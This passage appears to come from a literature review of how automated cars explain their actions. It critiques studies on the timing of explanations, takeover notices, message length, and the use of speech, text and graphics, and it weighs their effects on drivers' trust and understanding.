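The main finding comes from comparing the before drive with the silent drive and the after drive, but the before drive has no event in common with either. Du and colleagues varied the order of the drives and included one event of each type in every drive. This controls for practice and tiredness, but a truck that has stopped abruptly is still more alarming than a slow, oversized vehicle.

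On the drive with early explanations, the car slowed down, changed its route and pulled over for a siren. On the drive with late explanations, it changed lanes twice. If people find an automated lane change more worrying than gentle braking, they would have trusted the car less on that drive no matter when it explained itself. The choice of events could also have favoured late explanations, since a police car with its siren on may be the most stressful event in the table. Du and colleagues do not list this problem among their limitations. To remove it, they would have had to rotate the events among the drives, so that some people heard about the truck beforehand and others afterwards.

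A second measure of trust is less exposed to this problem because participants were asked about the methods rather than particular events. At the end of the session, they ranked the four methods by how much they had trusted the car with each, using descriptions such as "Information provided before events". They ranked both the early explanation and the permission request above silence and above the late explanation (*p* < 0.001 for all four comparisons). However, asking about methods also makes the answers closer to opinions about how cars should communicate than to reactions to this car.

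Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, also report that drivers favour explanations before an action. Their source is an earlier paper by the same Michigan group, so their report adds little independent support.

### Asking for permission

Participants ranked the car that asked for permission about as high as the car that explained itself and then acted (*p* = 0.308). But they gave the car that asked for permission lower ratings for trust (*p* = 0.04), likeability (*p* = 0.031) and intelligence (*p* = 0.041). Its trust ratings were not significantly higher than those of the silent car.

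Du and colleagues suggest that the ranking and the ratings measured different ideas of trust. The rating questions are about competence and reliability, and a car that asks what to do may seem unable to decide for itself. In the ranking, participants could use their own idea of trust, and some may have ranked the car higher for giving them a say.

The events themselves may also explain why participants had a low opinion of the car's intelligence. One of the car's three requests was "Unclear lane lines, reroute?", which shows that it has trouble with faded markings. On the before drive, the car changed its route because of a traffic jam, which had nothing to do with its abilities. Participants might have thought less of a car that had trouble with lane lines even if it had never asked them anything.

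The ratings don't show whether asking permission makes a car safer. In the invented lane-change example, asking was worth the driver's attention only if it helped the driver catch bad suggestions. The Michigan car's proposals were all reasonable, and Du and colleagues do not report how often anyone refused one. Asking also makes little sense for some manoeuvres. A passenger who hears "Emergency vehicle approaching, pull over and stop?" has only one sensible answer, and waiting for it delays the ambulance.

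### When the passenger is busy

People in an automated car often have something else to do and may not want constant explanations. Atakishiyev and colleagues cite an on-road study by Kim and colleagues in which people favoured explanations in critical and risky traffic over continuous information about the car's behaviour.

*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) tested more selective announcements. Through a virtual-reality headset, 41 people aged 19 to 30 experienced rides in the front passenger seat of a fully automated car. They watched the road, did a counting task with regular breaks on a phone, or watched a video on the phone. In half the rides, a voice announced every event immediately. In the other half, it followed a plan the researchers had fixed in advance for six events. It announced an emergency vehicle at once, waited 20 seconds before mentioning a later arrival time or a blocked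 drop-off point, and did not mention a mild slowdown, a pedestrian crossing or a work zone.

| Rating (1 to 7) | Every event at once | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 3.71 | 2.14 |
| Appropriateness | 4.50 | 5.09 |
| Usefulness | 4.51 | 3.71 |
| Trust | 4.95 | 4.96 |

Passengers felt much less interrupted by the selective voice and thought it communicated more appropriately, but they found it less useful and did not have more trust in its decisions.

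Passengers rated both of the messages that the voice postponed about a point more appropriate when delayed than when immediate, with no significant loss of usefulness. These messages had a different use from the explanations in the Michigan study, which found that late explanations do no good. A passenger can still act on a later arrival time 20 seconds after the car calculates it, but the reason for a lane change is no longer useful on that occasion once the car has completed it. A message can therefore wait as long as the person can still use the information.

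When passengers were watching the road, the average usefulness rating dropped from 4.71 to 2.39 without a message about the pedestrian, even though they could see the pedestrian for themselves. They also did not find silence any more appropriate than the message. One participant wanted an announcement of important events because it "confirms that the car noticed the event too". A message about a visible hazard can thus tell people whether the car has detected it, which they can't see. Participants who already trusted automated vehicles liked the selective voice more, relative to the constant one, than other participants did.

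This design is stronger than the Michigan one in one respect, because passengers met closely matched versions of the same six events with both voices. However, Hamid and colleagues tried only one alternative for each event, so their results can't show whether passengers would have preferred a delayed message about the pedestrian. Small differences in the ratings also may not come from the message or its timing. Both voices gave the same message about the emergency vehicle at the same moment, but passengers rated the interruption 1.90 with one voice and 2.46 with the other, a statistically significant difference. The other five differences in interruption were much larger, at about 1.5 to 2.3 points.

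None of these passengers had to take the wheel. In a level 4 car, it is considerate to delay a spoken explanation until a break in the passenger's video, but a level 3 driver who has to take over at roadworks needs to hear it in time, even if it interrupts the video.

### Thirty seconds' notice of a handover

Wiehr and colleagues' 2021 simulator experiment varied both the timing of the message and whether it contained a reason. While the car drove, 23 people aged 21 to 29 played the number game 2048 on a tablet. Fifteen seconds before a construction zone, a beep signalled them to take over, and they confirmed by pressing a button on the steering wheel. Each person went through four handovers, one for each combination of timing and content.

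| Condition | 30 seconds before the zone | 15 seconds before the zone | Mean rank (1 = best) | Time pressure (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beep only | Nothing | Beep | 3.61 | 6.57 |
| Reason at the beep | Nothing | Beep, then the reason | 2.83 | 5.53 |
| Notice | Plain warning | Beep | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| Notice with reason | Warning and the reason | Beep | 1.70 | 5.35 |

Participants preferred an early notice, with or without a reason, to a beep alone and to a beep with a reason. They did not rank the beep with a reason significantly higher than the beep alone, after correction for the number of comparisons. They also did not significantly prefer an early notice with a reason to one without (*p* = 0.648).

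In a rough comparison of mean ranks, the early warning improved a method's rank by 1.4 places, averaged over the conditions with and without a reason. The reason improved the rank by about half a place, averaged over the conditions with and without the warning, and nearly all of that improvement came from the two conditions without an early warning.

The study was too small to show that adding a reason has no value. Wiehr and colleagues had planned for 48 participants, but the pandemic closed their university. The early notice with a reason ranked 0.17 of a place higher than the plain early notice, with a standard error of 0.38, so the true difference could plausibly range from half a place against the reason to almost a whole place in its favour. Thirteen people ranked the notice with a reason first, and eight ranked the plain notice first.

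The results for time pressure give less support for including a reason. Wiehr and colleagues emphasise that drivers felt most rushed with the beep alone, but the plain notice differs more from the other conditions. Drivers who heard it reported less than half as much time pressure as those in any other condition, including the one that gave a reason equally early. Wiehr and colleagues do not directly test the difference between the plain notice and the early reason. Based on the published averages and spreads, it is about 0.85 of a standard deviation. That is large, but with several comparisons and only 23 people, one large gap could easily appear by chance.

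Neither trust nor the other scores on the workload questionnaire differed significantly between the conditions. Participants had only one short handover of each kind, so they had little basis for changing their trust. The null result is weak evidence that reasons don't affect trust, but it doesn't support the claim that they increase it.

The interviews explain some of the rankings. Nine people found the beep alone too fast, too sudden or too pressuring. When the reason came with the beep, one participant knew at first that it was time to take over, "but then I forgot because the explanation distracted me". Thirteen praised the early notice with a reason, saying for instance that they felt prepared or more focused. Eight, including some of those thirteen, complained that it took too long or contained too much information. One participant who preferred the plain notice liked being able to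 "get an idea of the situation by myself".

That last participant may have been reacting to a quirk of the scene. According to the paper's timeline, the other vehicle appeared in front of the driver only during the 15 seconds after the beep. A driver who heard about an erratic red car at the 30-second mark would have looked up and seen no such car. The early reason could still prepare drivers for the red car, but they couldn't check it against the road when they heard it. Wiehr and colleagues suspect that trying to do so may have distracted people from the handover.

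A real car could rarely give such a reason that early. Wiehr and colleagues accept that no car could predict half a minute in advance that someone nearby will run a red light. They therefore distinguish long-term hazards, which leave time for an explanation, from short-term ones, which need a different kind of notification.

### How long it takes to say why

The reason in the 2021 experiment was 35 words long in the published English translation. The car would need 14 seconds to say those words at an unhurried 150 words a minute.

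| Message | Words | Time at 150 words a minute | Left of a 15-second window |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Obstacle ahead" | 2 | 0.8 s | 14.2 s |
| "The red car ahead keeps changing lanes" | 7 | 2.8 s | 12.2 s |
| The study's plain notice | 15 | 6 s | 9 s |
| The study's reason | 35 | 14 s | 1 s |

If the car started giving the reason at the beep, it would finish one second before reaching the construction zone. By then, at 50 km/h, it would have covered 194 of the 208 metres, so a driver who waited for the end of the message would have 14 metres in which to take over. A driver who acted sooner would have to look for the red car while still listening to the message about it. The construction zone is mentioned only at the end of the message, so the driver would not learn where they had to take over by until the car was almost there.

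The participants heard German, and synthetic speech can be faster than this. The computer voice in *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues, 2024) took 3.2 seconds to speak a 12-word English sentence, which is 225 words a minute. At that rate the 35 words would take a little over nine seconds and leave the driver almost six. This makes the problem less severe, but the message still takes up more than half of the window.

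Giving the long reason at the 30-second mark narrowly avoids this conflict, because its 14 seconds of speech would fill nearly all of the interval before the beep. The plain notice would leave nine seconds of quiet. This difference may be why drivers felt more rushed with the early reason than with the plain notice, although both gave them the same 30 seconds. In one place, the paper describes the combined condition as including both the plain notice and the reason. Together they have 50 words and would take 20 seconds at the slower rate, so the speech would still be playing when the beep sounded.

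The experiment compared a short notice with a very long reason of 35 words, and drivers gained little from the reason at that moment. A shorter reason, such as "The red car ahead keeps changing lanes", might have done better, because a driver can hear it in under three seconds and still have most of the interval to look around.

Once a message lasts only a few seconds, though, there seems to be little benefit in reducing it to fragments. Gundappa and colleagues asked people in an online experiment to solve problems for a semi-autonomous drone, and compared full sentences with fragments. "Strong wind! High altitude!" has a third as many words as the full sentence but still lasted 2.1 seconds, compared with 3.2, probably because of the pauses. People who heard the fragments responded no faster and no more accurately.

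### How much time drivers need

Whether there is time to give a reason before a takeover depends on how quickly people take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject and defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Researchers usually count a turn of the wheel by more than two degrees or a press of the brake by more than 10%. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 520 cases by Zhang and colleagues, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. At that speed, the typical driver would take over before the first sentence of the 35-word reason had finished, and would hear the rest while driving.

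In the same meta-analysis, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Takeover times also have a long tail of slow responses, so a car that allows only the average time will leave some drivers far too little. Liang and colleagues calculated a shorter average from 1,143 takeovers on the road reported by four manufacturers. It was 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis.

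In one experiment they cite, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. To cover drivers two standard deviations slower than average, a designer would have to allow eight seconds. If nobody could begin to take over until the message ended, a 15-second window would leave seven seconds for the message, or about 17 words at the slower speaking rate. This limit is cautious, because many drivers can listen and act at the same time, but a 35-word reason is about twice the limit.

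Fifteen seconds is long by the standards of this research. Wiehr and colleagues cite Eriksson and Stanton's review of 25 studies of urgent takeovers, in which the cars gave an average of 6.4 seconds' warning and drivers reacted after about three. That would leave drivers about three and a half seconds to deal with the hazard, so only a very short explanation could help.

Drivers also start steering long before they have stable control of the car. In a study by Merat and colleagues, they needed around 40 seconds to regain it. A driver who takes the wheel three seconds after the beep in Wiehr and colleagues' experiment would therefore reach the construction zone well before regaining stable control. This strengthens the case for early notice, which lets the driver recover some awareness of the traffic before the car hands over.

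According to Liang and colleagues, drivers take over better as the available time rises above what they need, but worse once it becomes unnecessarily long. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long a particular driver will need in a particular situation, then add a buffer. If the car gives a reason for its request, the calculation should also include the length of the message.

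The danger of false alarms might be an argument for giving drivers the reason for a request. A driver who gets an early request and sees an empty road may well conclude that the system is mistaken. A message such as "Roadworks around the bend" would explain why there is nothing to see yet. No experiment described here has tested this.

### Liking a message and taking over well

Wiehr and colleagues reported no takeover times, steering data or crashes, so their rankings show only which messages people liked. People can like a message that doesn't improve their driving, as Koo and colleagues' participants probably did with "Obstacle ahead". Evidence on takeover performance from other studies supports giving early notice more firmly than it supports giving reasons.

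Gundappa and colleagues summarise an experiment in which van der Heiden and colleagues played a warning sound 20 seconds before the takeover request. Drivers who heard it braked sooner after the request, and their heart rates rose less. The sound gave no reason for the takeover, so this benefit came from the advance notice alone. Wiehr and colleagues cite related findings that drivers who heard an early alert looked at the road more before the handover and left their other task earlier.

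Explanations given with the request have had mixed results. Gundappa and colleagues describe an experiment by Walch and colleagues in which drivers watching a video had four or six seconds before the car entered fog. The drivers were significantly slower to grip the steering wheel when an explanation accompanied the request. As Gundappa and colleagues point out, gripping a wheel requires no knowledge of the situation, so an explanation could only delay it.

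Drivers can react more slowly to a takeover request and still take over well. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026) compared simple alerts with more informative ones. When the car combined a visual display with vibration, the simple alert produced the fastest reactions but also the most abrupt manoeuvres. More informative alerts delayed the first reaction but led to the gentlest driving afterwards. Gold and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they shortened the time available. Which alert a researcher would recommend therefore depends on whether they measure reaction time or smoothness.

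A driver with only a few seconds may find it more useful to know what to do than why. Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, tested this with 45 people who watched videos of a car on an empty four-lane road. A symbol appeared for three-quarters of a second, indicating a lane change, a speed change, or only that one of the two would follow. Participants then pressed a button to move left or right, or to speed up or slow down.

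People responded about 40 milliseconds faster when the symbol indicated which task to expect. A car at 50 km/h travels a little over half a metre in that time. Participants made errors in fewer than 1% of trials with either kind of symbol. They each completed 240 trials, nobody steered a car, and the symbols gave no reasons, so the experiment shows at most that it helps to announce the type of action a driver will have to take.

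Its other result is more relevant to the gap between a notice and a beep. In half of the trials, Berger and colleagues interrupted participants after the symbol by making them decide whether a string of letters was a real word. The advantage of the informative symbol shrank from 50 to 37 milliseconds. Drivers in Wiehr and colleagues' experiment faced a longer interruption of the same kind, because they could return to their game after the notice and play until the beep. Berger and colleagues recommend that cars block phone calls during a takeover. Similarly, a car might pause the game when it gives an early reason, so that the driver doesn't lose track of the red car while adding up tiles.

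The best support for giving the reason itself comes from two experiments in which people could not easily have worked out the problem without it. Gundappa and colleagues' drone operators chose the right response more often when they heard the reason and saw the relevant instruments highlighted. They had ten seconds for the message and up to seven more to respond, which is a long time by the standards of driving. Strong wind doesn't show on a camera image, and an operator who saw only a mountain ahead might have climbed into the wind. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, fog hid the stopped vehicle until it was very close.

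None of these experiments tests whether people take over better after an early reason than after an equally early notice of the same length. Wiehr and colleagues' four conditions would need only modest changes to test this. Drivers would hear either a reason of about seven words or a plain notice of the same length 30 seconds before the zone, and the researchers would record where drivers looked, when they took the wheel and how close they came to the red car. Until someone runs that experiment, the safest design is a short notice well before the handover, then a short reason if the cause is hard to see, and only the signal to act once the driver has to take the wheel.

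## Speech, text and graphics

Even when a car has a good reason for a decision and enough time to explain it, its designers still have to choose between speech, text and graphics. A voice can announce that the red car ahead keeps changing lanes, a screen can show the same words, or a display can outline the red car on the windscreen. The choice matters because driving already occupies the eyes.

Speech lets drivers keep watching the road, but it takes time and comes at a fixed pace, and a driver who misses a word can't go back to it. Text stays on the screen, so the driver can reread it, but each reading means looking away from the traffic. Graphics show location better than cause. An outline identifies the right car at once, but it doesn't show that this car has changed lanes three times in ten seconds. Vibration in the seat can reach people who are neither looking nor listening, though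 it conveys very little information.

### Separate resources for eyes and ears

Researchers who compare media usually start from the psychologist Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory. As *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* summarises it, people have separate pools of attention for different senses. Tasks that use different senses can therefore run in parallel with less interference than tasks that compete for the same pool.

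Under the theory, a spoken reason should interfere less with steering through traffic than a written one. If the driver is on a phone call, that advantage should shrink or reverse. Speech should suit the driver with the tablet, whose eyes are on the puzzle before the handover and on the road after it. Someone with nothing else to do should manage about equally well with speech and text, so an experiment in which people only watch a video is a weak test of the theory.

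Giving a message in two media at once has a further advantage, because a driver who misses one may notice the other. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) cites work by Seppelt and Lee in which an interface that combined sight and sound had the best results for drivers' confidence and trust. It also cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which sound shortened drivers' reaction times, while visual information made their performance more efficient.

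### Adding a voice to text

Avetisyan and colleagues ran their own experiment online with 340 licensed American drivers. Each person watched six videos, 30 to 45 seconds long, in which an automated car did something puzzling, such as stopping abruptly before a pedestrian crossed from behind a bus. The explanations came at three levels, modelled on Endsley's levels of situation awareness, and each level added to the one before:

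- **Perception:** "Running pedestrian detected."
- **Comprehension:** "Pedestrian has an intention to cross the street."
- **Projection:** "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian."

A control group got no explanations. Every other participant got explanations at only one level. Some read them as text, and others read the text while a synthetic voice spoke the same words. No group got speech alone, so the experiment shows what a voice adds to text but not whether speech is better than text.

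Each video froze partway through for three multiple-choice questions, one for each level. People who also heard the explanation scored slightly higher than those who only read it (*p* = 0.040). The voice accounted for about 1% of the variation in scores, whereas the level of explanation, including having none, accounted for about 25%. The groups given each of the three levels all scored higher than the control group, but did not differ significantly from one another.

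These scores partly measure whether people took in the message. One practice question asked which road user was in front of the car, and a message such as "Running pedestrian detected" would answer a question like that. The test is therefore a fair way to compare how well different media convey a message, but it is weaker evidence that the explanations improved people's understanding of the traffic.

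The voice had no significant effect on trust (*p* = 0.789), but the level of explanation did. Trust was highest at the comprehension level, the only level at which it exceeded the control group's. When Avetisyan and colleagues split this result by medium, it was significant for text alone but not for text with speech. That doesn't show that text alone works better, because the effect of the level did not differ significantly between the two media (*p* = 0.272).

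The effect on satisfaction did depend on how much the explanation contained. Adding a voice made people significantly more satisfied at the projection level, where the explanation contained the most information. According to the paper's abstract, people were more satisfied with text alone at the two lower levels, but the results section reports no significant difference between the media at those levels. Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that both seeing and hearing a long message helps people take it in, while hearing a short one read aloud is just annoying. They also wonder whether people disliked the synthetic voice, since earlier research found natural speech easier to understand.

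Workload was highest at the comprehension level, mainly among people who only read the text. The voice may have reduced visual demand somewhat. But the researchers dropped the question about auditory demand for people who heard nothing, so the average scores for the two media are based on different sets of questions.

The participants were not driving and had no other task, so they were free to read. Under multiple resource theory, text should have caused them very little interference. The finding on trust is therefore weak evidence about a driver who has to read the same words while steering around traffic cones.

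### Speech against text

Avgousti's 2025 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, compared speech and text directly. In virtual reality, 36 people each took three rides in a fully automated car. On the third ride the car explained its actions, using a recorded human voice for 18 people and subtitles at the top of the view for the other 18. Both groups received the same messages, which gave an action and a reason, such as "The car is stopping. Obstacle ahead."

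Participants could press one button to tell the car to be more careful and another to override its decision. The car's plans were always sound, so Avgousti treated button presses as unnecessary and as a sign of low trust.

| Result on the third ride | Voice minus text | 95% confidence interval | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | +0.25 | −0.42 to 0.88 | 0.469 |
| Button presses | +1.06 | −2.06 to 4.17 | 0.519 |

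People who heard the explanations trusted the car slightly more but pressed the buttons slightly more often, and either difference could easily be due to chance. The intervals are too wide to show that the medium makes no difference. If the true difference in trust were as small as the one Avgousti observed, a study would need roughly 270 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. People's prior comfort with automation seems to matter more. Its correlation with trust was 0.48, while the difference between voice and text is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.12.

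Like the online videos, the rides tested text under favorable conditions. The subtitles appeared within the driving scene, so participants could read them without looking down at a dashboard. Participants also had no puzzle or phone to attend to.

In *The Impact of Modality, Technology Suspicion, and NDRT Engagement*, Zhang, Esterwood and colleagues (2023) considered it unclear whether the medium of an explanation affects how well it works. They studied the medium together with people's suspicion of technology and their non-driving-related tasks (NDRTs), such as solving a puzzle. A side task determines which senses are free, so the best medium for someone reading email may be the worst for someone on a call. Suspicion could matter because a wary passenger may want something to check. An outline around a red car shows that the automation has detected it, whereas a passenger has to take a spoken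 sentence about the car on trust until they find it themselves.

### Showing the path and speaking the reason

Speech is a weak way to convey a message about a place. Kaufman, Costa and Kimani (2024), in *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving on driving performance, cognitive load*, observed this with 41 licensed drivers who had no racing experience and were learning to drive on a racetrack. In a moving simulator, they drove the track, watched an automated car drive it for four laps, and then drove it again. During two of the four laps, the automated car coached them by explaining its driving, except in the control group.

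The directions concerned the racing line, the fastest path around the track. A voice might tell learners to move to the left edge, or the simulator might project a green line onto the road. Kaufman and colleagues thought the reasons were too complex for a simple graphic, so these were always spoken. Learners might hear, for example, that moving left widens the next turn and preserves momentum.

| What the coach gave | Learners | Distance from racing line, against control | Top speed, against control | Workload after the lesson |
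|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 10 | – | – | 13.1 |
| Spoken directions | 10 | Improved more | Improved less | 14.0 |
| Spoken directions and spoken reasons | 11 | No significant difference | No significant difference | 14.2 |
| Projected line and spoken reasons | 10 | Improved more | No significant difference | 11.9 |

Learners who heard only directions moved closer to the racing line, but gained about 9 mph less in top speed than the control group. Those who saw the line and heard the reasons also moved closer, without this shortfall in top speed. Those who got everything through speech did not differ significantly from the control group on any measure of driving.

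In interviews, learners who received all the information through speech called the amount "overwhelming", although the directions and reasons never overlapped. They also had to guess how far left "the left edge" was. Learners who saw the line did not complain of overload. Kaufman and colleagues had included spoken directions because multiple resource theory favours sound during a visual task. They concluded that turning words into positions on the track took an extra mental step, and that positions should be shown visually. On this account, the choice of medium should depend on the content as well as on which senses are free.

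The evidence for the projected line is weaker than it may appear from the table. Kaufman and colleagues compared each group with the control group, and report no direct test of the line against spoken directions. One group can differ significantly from the control while another doesn't, even if the two hardly differ from each other. The projected line's advantage over the control was only just significant, and the differences in workload were not significant. The line was also more precise than the words, since it marked an exact path through every corner. Spoken distances in metres might have reduced the difference, though they would have given learners even more to listen to.

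The learners were also memorising a track for later and could look wherever they liked during the lesson, whereas a driver at a handover has to act on the message at once. Splitting the information between speech and graphics could still work in the car. Near the construction zone, a line on the windscreen could show the path around the cones while a voice warns about the red car. Neither medium would then be used for information it conveys poorly.

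### Messages on the windscreen

A windscreen display, or augmented-reality head-up display, puts words and symbols in the driver's view of the road. Drivers can read the text with a shorter glance, but the display can also distract them. *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays* (Chen, Li and Chen, 2026) cites an experiment by Smith and colleagues in which some drivers in an emergency kept looking at the graphics instead of the real hazard. It also cites Wu and colleagues, who found that warning icons that moved with the hazard improved driving.

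A screen can show a whole message at once, while speech necessarily delivers it in order. Chen and colleagues tested whether a display should copy this feature of speech. They showed 21 drivers aged 20 to 30 videos of takeover requests, with seven seconds before a possible collision. One version displayed everything immediately. The other built up in stages:

1. "Please take over" appeared at once.
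2. The reason, such as "Vehicle breakdown ahead", joined it after 1.5 seconds.
3. The recommended action, such as a lane change to the right, followed after 3 seconds, with a line showing the path.

Both versions came in a static form and an animated one, with pulsing icons and text that changed colour.

| Measure | All at once | In stages |
|---|---|---|
| Time until first look at the message | 1.21 s | 0.60 s |
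| Number of looks at the message | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 69.9 | 78.3 |
| Rated comprehension (1 to 7) | 5.11 | 5.36 |

All four differences were statistically significant, but drivers did not accept the staged display significantly more. The advantages in time to first look and rated comprehension appeared only with the static version. Animation did not make people look sooner, and it made each look last longer.

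Chen and colleagues point out that the staged display contained less information for the first three seconds. Drivers may have looked at it less often because there was less to read, so the lower count doesn't prove that they read more efficiently. The study's measure of comprehension has a similar problem, because one of the three ratings it averaged was for whether the order of the information matched the participant's own thinking. A display designed around a particular order could score well on that rating without anybody understanding the situation better.

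The staging could also be dangerous in a real takeover. The average takeover time in the large meta-analysis was under three seconds, so a typical driver would already be steering or braking when the recommended action appeared. The participants watched on a desktop monitor and never took over, so the experiment couldn't measure this risk. A gradual display is much less risky when there is more time, as with a notice 30 seconds ahead.

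### People who can't hear or can't see the message

Multiple resource theory is about which senses are busy, but some people lack a sense altogether. Drivers with hearing loss may not hear a spoken explanation at all. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* notes that more than 430 million people have disabling hearing loss, and that deaf people can get a driving licence throughout the United States.

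In that experiment, 40 people in a level 3 simulator received takeover requests through an image, a vibrating seat or both. They started steering after 2.50 seconds with the image, 2.55 with the vibration and 2.13 with both. At the simulator's 60 mph, the car travels about ten metres in the time saved by using both. First reactions were also quickest with both, whether the signal was a plain alert, an instruction or information about a nearby vehicle. The benefit of using two senses therefore doesn't depend on sound.

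Vibration conveyed instructions poorly. When a pattern moving across the seat indicated which way to steer, without an accompanying image, drivers needed 2.94 seconds. They had to learn an unfamiliar code, and some had trouble feeling the vibrations. Even the informative signals only showed which side another vehicle was approaching from, so the experiment didn't test whether seat vibrations could convey why the car was giving up control.

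None of the participants reported hearing loss. Half wore earplugs under headphones that played white noise, and they performed about as well as the other half, which is unsurprising because none of the signals used sound. The result doesn't show how deaf drivers would respond, because people who have been deaf for years may scan the road differently from students who have worn earplugs for an hour.

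Blind passengers cannot use the outline on the windscreen or the text on the dashboard, so speech becomes their main way to learn why the car has stopped. Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, tested how much spoken information passengers want. Their 35 participants, 12 of whom had visual impairments ranging from moderate vision loss to complete blindness, followed a six-minute ride in a fully automated car through three online videos. All three showed the same dashboard. One had only safety-related signals in its audio, another added the car's manoeuvres and route, and the third also added sights and a description of the destination.

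Average trust rose from 3.10 out of 5 with the least information to 3.97 with the middle amount, and was about the same, 3.94, with the most. Visually impaired participants found the middle version more practical than the fullest one, while sighted participants rated the two about the same. Colley and colleagues concluded that the middle amount of information was enough.

The least informative version seems to have used sounds without speech, so the next version added both speech and information. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of speech from the benefit of more information. It also can't show which medium is best for these passengers, since all three versions relied on sound.

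The visually impaired participants disagreed in ways the averages don't show. One blind person wanted "a lot more info", such as the car's speed and how much of the journey was complete. Another wanted to switch the sightseeing off. Some could still use a high-contrast dashboard, but others could not see it.

No single medium serves all of these people, even when nobody is using a phone or listening to the radio. A car can reach most of them by giving the same reason in speech and on a screen, with vibration to attract attention, and by letting people turn off what they don't need. Avetisyan and colleagues' results suggest that this redundancy need not reduce trust, though some people may find it irritating when the message is short.

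### How well people understood

Participants in these studies mostly rated explanations, and few had to show that they understood one. Avgousti did not test comprehension, and Chen and colleagues measured it by asking people how clear the car's intentions seemed. Colley and colleagues' participants rated their own understanding higher when they heard more, but the researchers warn that this scale responds to the sheer amount of information.

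Kaufman and colleagues gave learners a five-question quiz on the racing line. Those who saw the line and heard the reasons tended to do better than those who got no explanation (*p* = 0.06) or only spoken directions (*p* = 0.10), but neither difference was significant. Neither of these two comparison groups heard the reasons, so the results also can't isolate the effect of the medium.

Avetisyan and colleagues' multiple-choice test is therefore the best evidence on comprehension among these driving studies, and it shows a small gain from adding speech to text. The voice improved scores by a similar amount at every level of explanation, but it made people significantly more satisfied only with the longest explanations, and it didn't affect their trust. A designer who relied on satisfaction ratings would have kept the voice for long messages and dropped it from short ones, where it apparently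 helped comprehension just as much. The questions were only about the traffic, though, so nobody had to explain why the car had stopped or predict when it would stop again.

Research on other automated decisions has looked more closely at understanding. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) found that text and dialogue had the most effect, though text worked less well for several participants, some of whom said they did not usually learn by reading. Dialogue improved understanding overall, although people seldom asked more than four or five short questions, mostly about minor details. The researchers think the conversation may have helped by getting people to express their own thoughts.

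A driver with fifteen seconds to take the wheel has no time for that conversation, but could have it after the construction zone. A passenger could have it just after the car brakes for no visible reason. If either has misunderstood why the car acted, talking it over could correct the mistake before the next manoeuvre.

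## Whether explanations raise trust, understanding or both

A driver who learns why the car acted may trust it less. Suppose the car hands over control at roadworks and explains that it can't follow temporary lane markings. The driver now understands the car better and has a good reason not to rely on it at the next roadworks. A passenger who hears a calm voice before every turn, by contrast, may trust the car more without learning anything about how it makes decisions. Researchers therefore can't infer either trust or understanding from a measure of the other.

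### Reasons given after a takeover

Körber and colleagues (2018) found such a separation in a driving simulator. Forty people, split into two equal groups, each took over from the automation three times. Some takeovers had an obvious cause and others didn't. One group received an explanation of each takeover about 14 seconds after the request, and the other received none.

People in the first group felt more strongly that they understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers, but they did not trust the car more. Their trust fell after a takeover caused by roadworks, while the other group's trust stayed the same after all three takeovers. Acceptance was equally high in both groups before and after the drive.

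The fall in trust could be a good or a bad result. Roadworks are usually easy to see, so drivers probably learned little about the road from the explanation, but they may have learned that the car can't drive through roadworks. Drivers without an explanation might have regarded the same takeover as a one-off. If the drivers who got the explanation then trusted the car less near roadworks and as much as before elsewhere, their trust was better calibrated. If the explanation irritated them by stating the obvious, they may have trusted the car less everywhere. A rating of the car as a whole doesn't show which of these happened.

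The experiment is weaker evidence that explanations never raise trust. With twenty people in each group, a difference must be about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large, for a simple comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Acceptance was also high from the start, so it had little room to rise. The explanations also came late, and in the Michigan experiment explanations raised trust when given before a manoeuvre but not after.

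The result for understanding comes from people's own ratings, so it doesn't show that they had the causes right.

### More trust without a reason

People can also come to trust a car more when it announces its actions without giving reasons. Du and colleagues summarise an experiment by Forster and colleagues (2017), in which people rated an interface that said aloud what the car was about to do higher for trust, usability and anthropomorphism (how human it seemed) than interfaces that did not explain the car's actions. This supports announcing actions aloud, but it doesn't show that giving reasons would have added anything. The higher anthropomorphism ratings also suggest that the voice itself may have contributed.

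A car can also show what it detects and leave people to work out the reason for its actions. *Development and evaluation of passenger assistance system concepts to reduce passenger discomfort* describes an experiment with an automated taxi that displayed traffic controls, its intended path or other road users. People trusted the taxi more when they had this information. A passenger who can see that the taxi has detected a red light hardly needs an explanation of why it is slowing down. The display would be less helpful if the taxi had detected five cars and was slowing down for only one of them.

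The best evidence of this kind comes from a study on real roads. In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) took passengers through traffic and used mixed reality to add graphics to their view. The graphics showed what the car had perceived, which parts of the scene it was attending to, or both, and appeared either constantly or only in risky situations.

When the graphics showed what the car had perceived, passengers reported more trust and felt safer and more aware of the situation, without reporting a higher mental load. These benefits appeared even though the display did not explain why the car made its decisions, perhaps because passengers mainly worried about whether the car had noticed a hazard. One participant in Hamid and colleagues' experiment similarly wanted confirmation that the car had noticed an event.

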